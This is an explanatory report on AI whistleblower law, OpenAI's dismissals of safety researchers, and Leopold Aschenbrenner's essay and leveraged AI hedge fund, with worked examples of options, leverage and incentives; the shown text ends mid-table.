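Employees who meet these conditions may report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company, according to the National Law Review. Developers may not use contracts to stop them. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, and must send the person who reported monthly updates on any investigation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that directors and officers must see the reports at least quarterly, except any director or officer the report accuses. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

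This turns part of the letter's second principle into law. But the company runs the anonymous channel, so a worried employee may not trust it to protect her identity.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would go further, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, whether or not the danger is illegal, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him after he sent its board a memo about poor security, the sort of report this provision would cover.

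AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the bill covers former employees and independent contractors and would stop companies from using arbitration clauses in employment contracts to keep these disputes private. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of late August, Congress had not enacted them.

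The European Union already had a general directive protecting whistleblowers, which was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. Like most American statutes, the directive protects only reports of lawbreaking. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, which makes more kinds of recklessness illegal. The directive also comes closest to the letter's fourth principle, because it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. However, it mostly helps staff who work in Europe, and most of the signatories' former colleagues work in California.

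| | Who it protects | Does the danger have to be illegal? | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees; for legal dangers, only those who handle safety risks | No, if it is catastrophic | State and federal authorities; people with authority in the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees; contractors | No | Regulators, Congress, supervisors |
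| EU directive (due to cover the AI Act from August 2026) | Workers, including former staff and contractors | Yes | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

The American measures focus on private reports to people who can investigate. When employees can warn without losing money, their losses no longer help show that they are sincere, but this matters less to a regulator who can demand the company's test results. The public gains less from the measures because it cannot demand those results.

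Companies also changed some of their own rules. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and in September 2026 Sam Altman promised to give outside safety evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, after Anthropic made a similar offer. No leading AI company appears to have adopted all four of the letter's principles as written.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of that summer's Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had allowed the research groups METR and Redwood Research six days to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

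OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not publish the details.

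The three gave their own accounts on X and in a joint letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies at OpenAI.

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes.
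- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and had kept his managers informed.
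- Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

These accounts agree on some of the facts. Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen, and Korbak agrees that he spoke to METR a great deal. The dispute is over whether they broke the rules and whether OpenAI would have fired them if they had worked on something else. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but Korbak and colleagues say staff were still working them out during the Hugging Face investigation.

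Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the messages, because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss a critic, and the critic may really have broken a rule. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but Balesni invited the company to write to the three with specific concerns and predicted that it would not. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar case from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied.

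Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", but the law probably does not treat the three fired employees as whistleblowers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who said that California protects people who report to the government or inside their own company. He knew of no law that covers disclosures to a private safety organisation, and did not think any law should. All three employees would have had a good claim to be "covered employees" under SB 53, but METR is not among the recipients the law lists. The "right to warn" signatories had asked for the option that is missing here, a protected way to report to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

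The fact that the three researchers lost their jobs is little evidence of their sincerity. Kokotajlo chose to risk his shares, but they say they were following the rules and had no reason to expect a penalty. They may also be bitter about losing their jobs. In their favour, they had worked on AI safety for years, and in their letter they ask for neither reinstatement nor money. They ask OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable and support open discussion. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

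Neither side appears to have said publicly what happened to their equity. They would ordinarily have lost any unvested equity, but their vested shares are probably safe because of a change OpenAI made in 2024. Hilton wrote in June of that year that, under the agreements people signed when they joined OpenAI, they could previously lose vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. OpenAI had withdrawn that clause by then. Under the old terms, all three could have lost their vested shares over the accusation OpenAI made in October 2026.

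Their former colleagues could still lose unvested equity. Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI has $2 million of it and concludes from the dismissals that working closely with METR carries a 5% chance of losing her job. Her expected loss is $100,000, even if she has no complaint and intends to follow every rule. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for a clear written policy on what staff may share, which would lower that expected loss.

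## Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and the fund built on it

People usually cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, in contrast to Kokotajlo, as the insider who got rich on his warning. On June 4, 2024, the day the "right to warn" letter appeared, he released a long essay about AI and a podcast interview announcing an investment fund. Two years later the fund had reportedly grown to $45 billion, and it then lost most of that within weeks. But he too had turned down money from OpenAI, and unlike Kokotajlo, he appears never to have got it back.

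### The dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. That year he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or its main research secrets. He told Patel that the colleagues and leaders who saw it mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security, management was angry with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning. By his account, someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

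When OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, it cited a different document, his notes on the safety and security measures that AI companies would need as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work). He had sent the notes to three outside researchers for comment. He said that staff did this all the time and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the notes, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. That was not much of a secret, because the company had publicly given its superalignment team a four-year horizon. OpenAI also complained that he had not at first remembered who had received the notes, and that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders.

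Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether his security memo contributed to his firing. He says OpenAI told him that it would only have warned him over the notes if it had not already warned him over the memo. According to Goldman, OpenAI's spokesperson said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed many of his other claims. Neither side has published the records that would settle it. Aschenbrenner's account is detailed and includes unflattering details, such as his poor memory of who had the notes and his lack of diplomacy, but he has a personal stake in how his firing is explained.

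### The equity he turned down

Aschenbrenner lost his job just before his first equity was due to vest, so he had no right to it. OpenAI offered him the equity, which he estimated was worth close to a million dollars, if he signed its exit agreement. He turned down the offer, telling Patel, "Freedom is priceless." Patel described him as a 22-year-old with no savings, so the equity would probably have been most of his wealth.

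OpenAI was threatening to take away shares that Kokotajlo had already earned, whereas it was offering Aschenbrenner shares he had not earned, which is closer to an ordinary severance deal. Aschenbrenner drew a similar distinction, calling it "pretty rough" to make people sign for vested equity but allowing that a severance agreement might be different.

That difference probably cost him the money for good, because when OpenAI backed down in May 2024, it promised not to cancel *vested* units, and he had none. No one has reported that the company later gave him the shares. If they were worth $1 million when OpenAI's valuation was $80 billion, they would be worth about $12 million at the $1 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in 2026, ignoring any new shares issued in between.

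It is hard to know how much of a sacrifice this was, because outsiders don't know what he was already planning. He launched the fund within about two months of losing his job, and Goldman reports that some former colleagues suspected he had begun preparing it while still at OpenAI. A promise never to criticise the company would have constrained both the essay and the interview. Hedge funds commonly charge investors 2% a year, or $4.5 million on a fund of $225 million, before the manager takes any share of the profits. If he expected fees of that size, he may have judged the freedom to speak to be worth more than $1 million on commercial grounds alone. If he had no plan for a fund in April, he was giving up most of what he could have owned, much as Kokotajlo was.

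### What *Situational Awareness* argued

The essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, runs to 165 pages. Aschenbrenner thought that a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, understood what was about to happen and that governments and investors did not. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. **AI will keep improving quickly.** The computing power used to train the best models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were worth about another threefold. Together that is a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold over the four years from 2023 to 2027. He thought this would plausibly be enough for AGI.
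2. **AI will then speed up its own development.** A company could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers and reach superintelligence within perhaps a year or two.
3. **All this needs an enormous build-out of chips and power.** Companies would go from spending billions of dollars on a computing cluster to spending hundreds of billions, and eventually a trillion.
4. **The AI companies cannot keep their secrets.** China could steal the models or the methods for making them. This was the complaint in his memo to the board.
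5. **Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.** He considered the problem solvable but thought that "failure could easily be catastrophic", in the words of a chapter summary by Aschenbrenner (2024) on a Stanford University page.
6. **The United States must stay ahead of China.** Superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and by 2027 or 2028 the American government would take over much of the work, because "no startup can handle superintelligence."

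The essay is therefore a warning, but Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure its AI laboratories and win the AI race, whereas Kokotajlo and Coxon wanted AI companies to slow down.

Patel attacked the second step hardest. He said the world has perhaps a hundred times as many researchers as it had a century ago, but progress is not a hundred times faster, and he asked why millions of artificial researchers would transform AI in a year. Aschenbrenner replied that each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so the extra researchers were needed just to keep progress steady, and a sudden, much larger increase would still speed it up. Patel also doubted that anyone could manage a million AI workers, given how badly people manage companies of a few thousand. Aschenbrenner accepted that most of the economy has bottlenecks like this but thought AI research had fewer, because it happens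 entirely on computers.

Aschenbrenner was less sure of the first step than the essay's reputation suggests. He told Patel that people underrated the "data wall", meaning the shortage of text to train AI models on. One recent model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and the largest public collection of web pages held only about 30 trillion. He saw "a real scenario where we stagnate" if nobody found a way round this.

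Aschenbrenner disclosed his financial interest from the start. The About page of the essay's website says that he "recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI" and names the four main backers. His biography on the Stanford page says the same, and he discussed the firm at length with Patel. A reader who downloaded the essay and never looked at the About page could have missed the disclosure.

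### From the essay to the fund

Those first backers were Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* also names the trading firm Jane Street and reports that the fund launched with about $225 million. Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had once worked at a hedge fund, as director of research.

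Aschenbrenner gave Patel two reasons for starting an investment firm when he expected AGI within a few years. He thought there was "a lot of money to be made", because share prices did not yet reflect the advances he expected. He also wanted independence, since most people who understood AI worked for the companies building it and could not speak freely. He said the firm would be a "brain trust" that advised important people as well as investing.

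Aschenbrenner looked for companies that earned most of their money from AI. If spending on AI chips doubles, a company that gets 80% of its sales from those chips grows by 80%, while one that gets 2% of its sales from them grows by 2%, even if its chips are just as good. He said that for a while Nvidia had been basically the only company with most of its sales in AI. He expected makers of other chips and memory to follow, then power companies, and he stressed that an investor had to get the order and timing right.

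The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, according to Goldman. An adviser to the fund told her that it had bought in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and other investors sold AI shares in a panic. A March article in Fortune (2026) described a portfolio that bet on electricity and computing capacity and largely avoided the companies that develop AI models. Such a strategy depends on the third step of the essay being right, but could do very well even if superintelligence never arrived.

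### Why $13.7 billion was not the size of the fund

Large investment managers in the United States must file a quarterly list of their US-listed holdings, called a 13F. The fund's list for March 31, 2026 added up to $13.7 billion, but about $8.5 billion of that was the face value of put options, so the total is not the amount of money Aschenbrenner was managing.

A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date, so it gains value when the share price falls. Suppose a fund pays $8 million for the right to sell $100 million of chip shares at today's price. If the shares fall by 30%, the fund can buy them for $70 million and sell them for $100 million, making $22 million after the cost of the options. If the shares rise, it loses the $8 million. Its 13F would list the options at $100 million, because the rules value an option by the shares it covers. At the same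 hypothetical price, $8.5 billion of puts would have cost Aschenbrenner's fund $680 million.

Subtracting the puts leaves $5.2 billion, but that still isn't the amount invested, because it includes call options (rights to *buy* shares) at face value. For example, Bankless lists calls on 409,000 shares of the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, listed in the filing at $55 million. The fund also owned 6.5 million Bloom shares outright, worth $879 million, or about $135 each. At that price, 409,000 shares are worth $55 million, so the figure is the value of the shares and doesn't show what the fund paid for the options.

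The filing can also make a fund look too small. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) notes that these filings leave out private companies, shares listed abroad and bets against a company made by selling borrowed shares. They also come out up to 45 days after the quarter ends. Two of the fund's most important holdings would have been missing: Anthropic, because it is private, and the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix, because its shares are listed abroad.

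The puts covered Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Intel and other companies that supply the AI boom, which looks odd for someone so optimistic about AI. He may have thought these shares too expensive, or wanted insurance against a general fall in chip stocks. The filing also shows calls on two of the same companies, Micron and TSMC. Without knowing the prices and dates in the contracts, an outsider cannot tell whether the fund would have gained or lost if Micron rose. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* noted in May that chip shares had risen strongly since March, so the puts had probably lost value by then.

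### The collapse of July 2026

In the 2024 interview, Patel asked Aschenbrenner how he would avoid ending up like the investors who were right about the internet and still lost their money. He answered that "not blowing up is task number one and two", and that the firm had to be able to survive a few wrong calls.

By mid-2026 the fund had borrowed heavily. It owned shares in memory-chip makers, data-centre operators and power suppliers, and had bet against software companies such as Adobe. In July both kinds of bet lost money. Investors worried that the vast spending on AI was not bringing clear returns, and chip shares had their worst month since 2002, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). SK Hynix and the American memory company Sandisk fell especially hard, while Adobe's shares rose.

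Banks that lend to a hedge fund hold the shares it owns as security. When those shares lose value, the banks demand more cash or collateral, called a margin call. The fund sold shares to meet these calls, which pushed prices down further. Rivals had also worked out what it owned and were betting that it would have to sell, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Roytburg relays. Aschenbrenner's fame made this easier, since other investors had been following his trades for months.

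On Friday, July 24, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that AI shares were at their most attractive prices since early 2025, and gave existing investors until August 1 to add money. The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses* attributes this to the Financial Times, which The Decoder also cites for the call for new capital. The Wall Street Journal's *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) partly supports this account. It reported that the firm needed cash from sales or "new capital commitments" to satisfy its lenders, but the available part of the story does not mention the letter. Aschenbrenner probably did invite investors to add money, but these reports do not establish how close to a forced sale he knew the fund to be when he wrote, or whether anyone sent money in response.

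By Wednesday, July 29, Aschenbrenner was trying to sell whatever he could. Roytburg cites a Bloomberg report that he offered private investors $3.5 billion of the fund's stake in Anthropic, but the deal fell through. That night he negotiated with two much larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium, while the Collison brothers spent hours at his offices. Before the market opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of his listed shares for more than 10% below their market price. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, Citadel took only the part of the portfolio that he had financed with borrowed money. He used the proceeds to repay the banks.

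In a letter to investors the same day, he said the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. "We let you down this month," he wrote in the letter, which Reuters reported (Sen and Saini, 2026). He compared what had happened to a bank run and said the fund had come closer to a permanent loss of capital than was acceptable.

Semafor compared the episode to Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 after borrowing heavily to buy shares in a few companies. Archegos left some of its lenders with huge losses, whereas Aschenbrenner repaid his lenders and kept the fund open. Citadel later unwound the positions at a profit, and the trade magazine Risk.net cited the deal in naming Citadel *Hedge fund of the year* (2026).

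### How a 19% fall becomes a 67% loss

Suppose investors put $100 into a fund, which borrows $250 and buys $350 of shares. Its exposure is 3.5 times its capital. If the shares fall by 19%, they are worth $283.50. The fund still owes $250, so the investors have only $33.50 left, a loss of about 67%.

| Shares owned per $1 of investors' money | Loss if the shares fall 19% | Fall that leaves investors with nothing |
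|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 19% | 100% |
| $2.00 | 38% | 50% |
| $3.50 | 67% | 29% |
| $4.50 | 86% | 22% |

The fall also leaves the fund in this example in more danger. It now has $283.50 of shares on $33.50 of capital, about 8.5 times exposure, so another 12% fall would wipe out its capital. To get back to 3.5 times, it would have to sell $166 of shares into a falling market.

Selling at a discount adds to the loss. Say the shares had fallen by only 11%, to about $311, leaving investors with $61. If the fund then repays its whole $250 loan by selling shares at 10% below the market price, it has to sell $278 worth, which leaves investors with about $34. The fall in prices has cost them 39% of their original money, and the discount has cost them another 28%. So a large part of Aschenbrenner's loss may have come from having to sell in a hurry, although nobody outside the fund knows the exact split.

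Reports differ slightly on how much Aschenbrenner borrowed. Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that he was "leveraged three to four times" and explains this as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. Investors more often use that phrase to mean *owning* three to four dollars of shares per dollar of capital, which requires borrowing only two to three. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, gives a ratio of roughly four-to-one, which is ambiguous in the same way.

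Even the lower reading is hard to reconcile with the size of the fall. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reports that the fund's listed portfolio dropped by more than 30% in the month. At 3.5 times exposure, a 30% fall would have erased all of the fund's capital and left it in debt. A 30% fall and a 67% loss fit an exposure of about 2.2 times. Most likely, the high figure applied only to the listed shares, while the stake in Anthropic and other private companies carried no debt and kept its value on paper. The fund also sold shares during the month, which would have reduced its exposure to the later falls.

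Cliff Asness, a veteran fund manager, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly formula calculates what share of one's money to stake on a bet to make it grow fastest in the long run. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money, the answer is 20% on every toss. But the formula relies on the gambler's own estimate of the odds, so even slight overconfidence can stop his money from growing. If the coin really lands heads 55% of the time, he should stake 10%, and staking 20% will typically give him no long-run growth, even though he is right that the coin favours heads.

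### How big was the fund?

| When | Reported figure | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2024 | About $225 million (The Next Web) | Money from the first backers |
| October 2025 | Over $1.5 billion (Goldman) | Assets under management |
| March 31, 2026 | $13.7 billion (13F filing) | US-listed holdings, with options at face value |
| Early July 2026 | About $45 billion (CNBC) | The fund before July's losses |
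| July 2026 | "Well over $20 billion" (Zuckerman and colleagues) | Assets under management |
| July 30, 2026 | About $10 billion (Roytburg, citing the Wall Street Journal) | What remained after the sale to Citadel |

Ynetnews' *AI boom bet unravels* attributes the $45 billion figure to one person who spoke to CNBC, though Roytburg's account gives the same figure. It is inconsistent with a 67% loss that left $10 billion. Starting from $45 billion, a 67% loss would leave about $15 billion, and a fall to $10 billion would be a 78% loss. If the fund lost 67% and had $10 billion left, it held about $30 billion at the end of June, which is consistent with "well over $20 billion".

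The $45 billion may include some borrowed money, or investors may have withdrawn some of theirs. Calcalist cites Reuters for a listed portfolio of roughly $16 billion that lost 67%, but the Reuters story by Sen and Saini applies the 67% to the fund's whole portfolio. The Free Press claims that Aschenbrenner lost $35 billion, which is $45 billion minus $10 billion and so is only as reliable as the $45 billion figure. A loss of about $20 billion is easier to reconcile with his own letters.

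The percentages for the year are consistent. According to the Financial Times, the fund was up 439% by the end of June, so $100 invested on January 1 had become $539. A 65% loss in the third quarter would reduce that to $188.65, a gain of 88.65% for the year, which is close to the 88.5% the fund reported. The fund was up 80% for the year at the end of July, so it recovered by about 5% in August and September.

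An annual gain of 88.5% would be excellent for almost any fund, but it applies to someone who invested in January and stayed. Someone who invested $100 on July 1 had $35 by the end of September. Investors seem to have added a lot of money during the good months, because a 439% gain on the $1.5 billion of October 2025 would bring it to only about $8 billion, far short of $30 billion. Strong returns late in 2025 could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

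Jane Street may be one of the investors who added money as the fund rose. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, Bloomberg) reports Jane Street as saying that July had left its stake flat for the year, though still up since it first invested. The fund as a whole was then up 80% for the year. Buying more at high prices would explain the difference, although Jane Street may also have invested on different terms.

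Aschenbrenner's personal gain or loss is unknown. A spokesperson said in 2025 that he had almost all his net worth in the fund, so he presumably lost heavily in July along with his investors. He is presumably still far richer than a million dollars of OpenAI equity would have made him.

### After the collapse

Within a week he was investing again and had placed a new $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc. In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenaed major banks for information about the fund's trading. In *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) note that such an inquiry does not mean the regulator suspects the fund of anything and may end without action. The fund said it would cooperate and that regulators could be expected to look closely at any fund with such dramatic losses.

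On November 24 he sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages, which a stock analyst later posted online. He reported the 65% loss and said he was hiring a chief risk officer. The fund had stopped borrowing and betting against shares, and was not taking new money. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, quotes him on the risk to the fund: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

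The loss had not made Aschenbrenner more cautious about AI. He predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and thought 2027 alone could bring as much progress as the previous three years. By the end of 2027, he expected the leading AI companies to have combined revenue of more than $1 trillion a year, and more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 share index to be at risk of having little value. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese report for Tencent, sets out his reasoning. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents were doing about eight days of work for each day a human worked, up from 0.7 in May 2025. He estimated that AI was already progressing at 1.5 to 2 times its former pace.

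His forecast for 2027 requires that pace to rise to about threefold, so the acceleration must have begun and must also continue. His model gave a range of two to six years of progress in one year.

The letter was an attempt to keep his existing investors, who had just lost two-thirds of their money in a month and might well have wanted the rest back. He was not immediately trying to raise money, since the fund was closed to new investors.

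The letter's figures stop at the end of September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* notes that the reported results do not include a further fall in AI shares in October. Without borrowing, the fund would lose 19% if the shares it holds fell 19%, so another loss like July's is unlikely. But the fund has not published an October return, and as of early December nobody outside the fund could say whether it was still up 88.5% for the year.

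The 13F filing for September 30 was as poor a guide to the fund's size as the March one. It showed $1.58 billion of holdings, but the fund must have had around $10 billion. Much of the rest was in Anthropic, which was still private, and probably in foreign companies such as SK Hynix.

### His ties to Anthropic

Aschenbrenner's fund began by investing in listed shares and mostly avoided AI developers, but Anthropic later became its largest private investment. Noqta puts the stake at about $5 billion in July 2026. That is plausible, since he had offered to sell $3.5 billion of it, and it would be about half a percent of Anthropic at the $965 billion valuation given in *Aschenbrenner makes quick return after near-collapse of Situational Awareness*. He turned down shares in OpenAI and now manages a much larger holding in its main rival, though most of the money belongs to his investors.

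By keeping the stake in July, he stayed invested in the company he was most optimistic about. But because the shares were private, he could not sell them quickly at an acceptable price when the banks wanted cash. Anthropic's listing in November largely solved that problem. Afterwards, about 70% of the fund was in listed companies and 30% in private ones, according to Hedgeweek. He told investors he might reduce the Anthropic holding but still thought the shares very attractive at the listing price.

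Aschenbrenner also has personal ties to Anthropic. On the weekend after the sale to Citadel, he married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They met at the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, where both worked before his exchange collapsed in 2022. Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate Sholto Douglas is a researcher at Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner has hosted social events for Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

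In his November letter, he favours Anthropic and expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors. Anyone relying on that advice would want to know about both the shares and the marriage, though none of this is evidence that anyone gave him confidential information.

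## Whether profiting from a forecast makes it less believable

Aschenbrenner's fund leads some people to trust his forecast more, because he has invested based on it, and others to trust it less, because he stands to gain if they believe it. Publicly promoting a view that raises the value of one's own investments is known as talking one's book.

| | Betting on one's beliefs | Talking one's book |
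|---|---|---|
| First premise | A person who invests on a forecast loses money if it is wrong | A person who holds an investment gains when its price rises |
| Second premise | Few people risk their own money on a forecast they do not believe | The price rises when enough other people believe the forecast, whether or not it is true |
| Conclusion | He probably believes the forecast | He has a reason to make it sound more certain than he thinks it is |

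Both arguments can be right about the same person, because the first is about what he believes and the second is about what he tells other people.

Suppose a chip maker's shares will be worth $300 in 2028 if AGI has arrived by then and $80 if it has not. They cost $100 today, so the price implies about a 9% chance of AGI, ignoring interest and risk. A fund manager who puts the chance at 30% values the shares at $146 and buys them. But anyone who put the chance above 9% would also buy, so his purchase does little to support him if he tells the public that AGI is 90% likely.

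Now suppose he publishes an essay that persuades other investors to raise their estimate to 25%. The shares rise to $135, and he can sell at a 35% profit years before anyone knows whether he was right. If he had to hold them until 2028, he would get $300 or $80 no matter what people thought of the essay. So a bet is better evidence of belief when the bettor cannot sell early.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that his firm would not do well if he was wrong about AGI arriving this decade. He also said, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." That profit would come from other investors changing their minds.

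### Whether he wrote before he bought

Someone who publishes a forecast before buying shares has none to promote, and he benefits if others stay sceptical until he has finished buying. Son (2026) reports in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that Aschenbrenner released his essay in June 2024 and launched his hedge fund that July. Unless he already owned AI shares personally, he was not trying to raise the price of anything he held.

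He did want investors, however. His four main backers had committed before the essay appeared, but the fund needed more money to grow, and the essay helped attract it. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, told Fortune (2025) that he found the essay "provocative". He put his own money into the fund and became an adviser to it.

When Aschenbrenner wrote to investors in November 2026, predicting superintelligence in 2028, he had billions of dollars invested in that outcome. Five days before the letter, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that he was talking to banks about borrowing again and considering raising outside money in 2027. Neither plan was final, but both depended on keeping people optimistic. He therefore had more to gain from being believed in 2026 than in 2024, so readers have more reason to check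 his later numbers.

### Whose money was at risk

Aschenbrenner has almost all his net worth in the fund, according to his spokesperson, so he loses money when his investors do. But he had no savings when he left OpenAI, so nearly all of the fund's first $225 million must have belonged to other people.

Most of the later money came from wealthy individuals, according to 鲍 in *“AI股神爆仓”前*, a Chinese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Pension funds and university endowments mostly stayed away because Aschenbrenner had no investment record. Many investors agreed to lock up their money for years, which PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* calls a sign of confidence. This also helped Aschenbrenner, because those investors could not all withdraw after a bad month.

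Fees can make a manager's bet much safer than it looks. Suppose a manager has $1 million of his own in a $225 million fund that charges the traditional 2% of assets a year and 20% of profits.

- **The fund gains 50%.** He makes $500,000 on his own money and collects about $27 million in fees.
- **The fund loses 50%.** He loses $500,000 of his own money and still collects $4.5 million in fees, from which he has to pay his staff.

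A manager on these terms could make money from a forecast he thought was probably wrong. Most funds limit this by charging no further share of profits until they have recovered an investor's losses. Someone who joined Aschenbrenner's fund at the start of July 2026 and lost 65% would need a gain of about 186% to break even.

The protection that fees give a manager also matters less as his own stake in the fund grows. If Aschenbrenner left his earnings in the fund, he had far more than $1 million there by the summer of 2026 and must have lost a great deal in July.

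He gave Patel another reason the bet was safer for him than it looked. A friend had joked that the firm was "perfectly hedged" for him. If AGI arrived this decade, his intelligence would be less valuable but the firm would make him rich; otherwise, the firm would do badly but he would still be in his "twenties and smart".

Aschenbrenner's bet is good evidence that he believes AI will advance quickly, because it went well beyond a hedge. A young researcher might invest in AI companies mainly to protect himself against AI taking his job, even if he thought that fairly unlikely, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. But people do not usually put almost everything they own into a hedge, or keep it in a fund that borrows heavily.

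A forecaster's bet on his own forecast is weaker evidence that he is right than that he believes it. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, used the fund's collapse to argue that conviction drives investors into the concentrated, leveraged positions that can ruin them (Knab (2026), in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*). On that view, outsiders can infer from a very large bet how sure the bettor is, but a badly overconfident person would bet even more.

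The fund's results do not settle the matter either. In early 2025 it reported about $459 million in Intel call options, which looked prescient when Intel's shares rose that summer. Fortune attributes the rise to investments by the US government and Nvidia, which are not evidence of when AGI will arrive. The fund's losses in July 2026 came largely from borrowing. Jerry Diao, who runs a Wall Street coaching firm, told Son that many people had seen the losses coming, but that Aschenbrenner's views on AI might still be "correct in the long run".

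### What readers could know about his positions

Aschenbrenner disclosed the investment firm when he released the essay, which counts in his favour. Readers who know that an author runs an AI fund can allow for that interest, but to do so correctly they need to know what the fund holds.

In March 2026, Aschenbrenner's AI fund held put options on Nvidia's shares. A reader who knew only that he ran an AI fund would probably have assumed that he wanted the shares to rise. The fund disclosed the options only weeks later, in a 13F filing that didn't include the terms needed to work out how much he stood to gain.

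According to 鲍, some of the fund's own investors had complained before the collapse that he disclosed too little, and some had warned him about how much he was borrowing.

### Which of his claims would make him money

Whether Aschenbrenner has an interest in being believed depends on the claim. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reports that the fund's largest holdings in early 2026 included the memory companies Sandisk and Micron and the data-centre operators Nebius and CoreWeave. The fund also owned a stake in Anthropic and bet against software companies. The table compares these positions with the essay's main claims, as listed in a Stanford summary.

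| Claim | What would happen to the fund if more people believed it | Does he gain from exaggerating it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving quickly | Chip and memory shares rise, and so does Anthropic; software shares may fall, which also helps | Yes |
| AI will soon speed up its own development | The same at first, but higher interest rates could later hurt shares | Yes, for a while |
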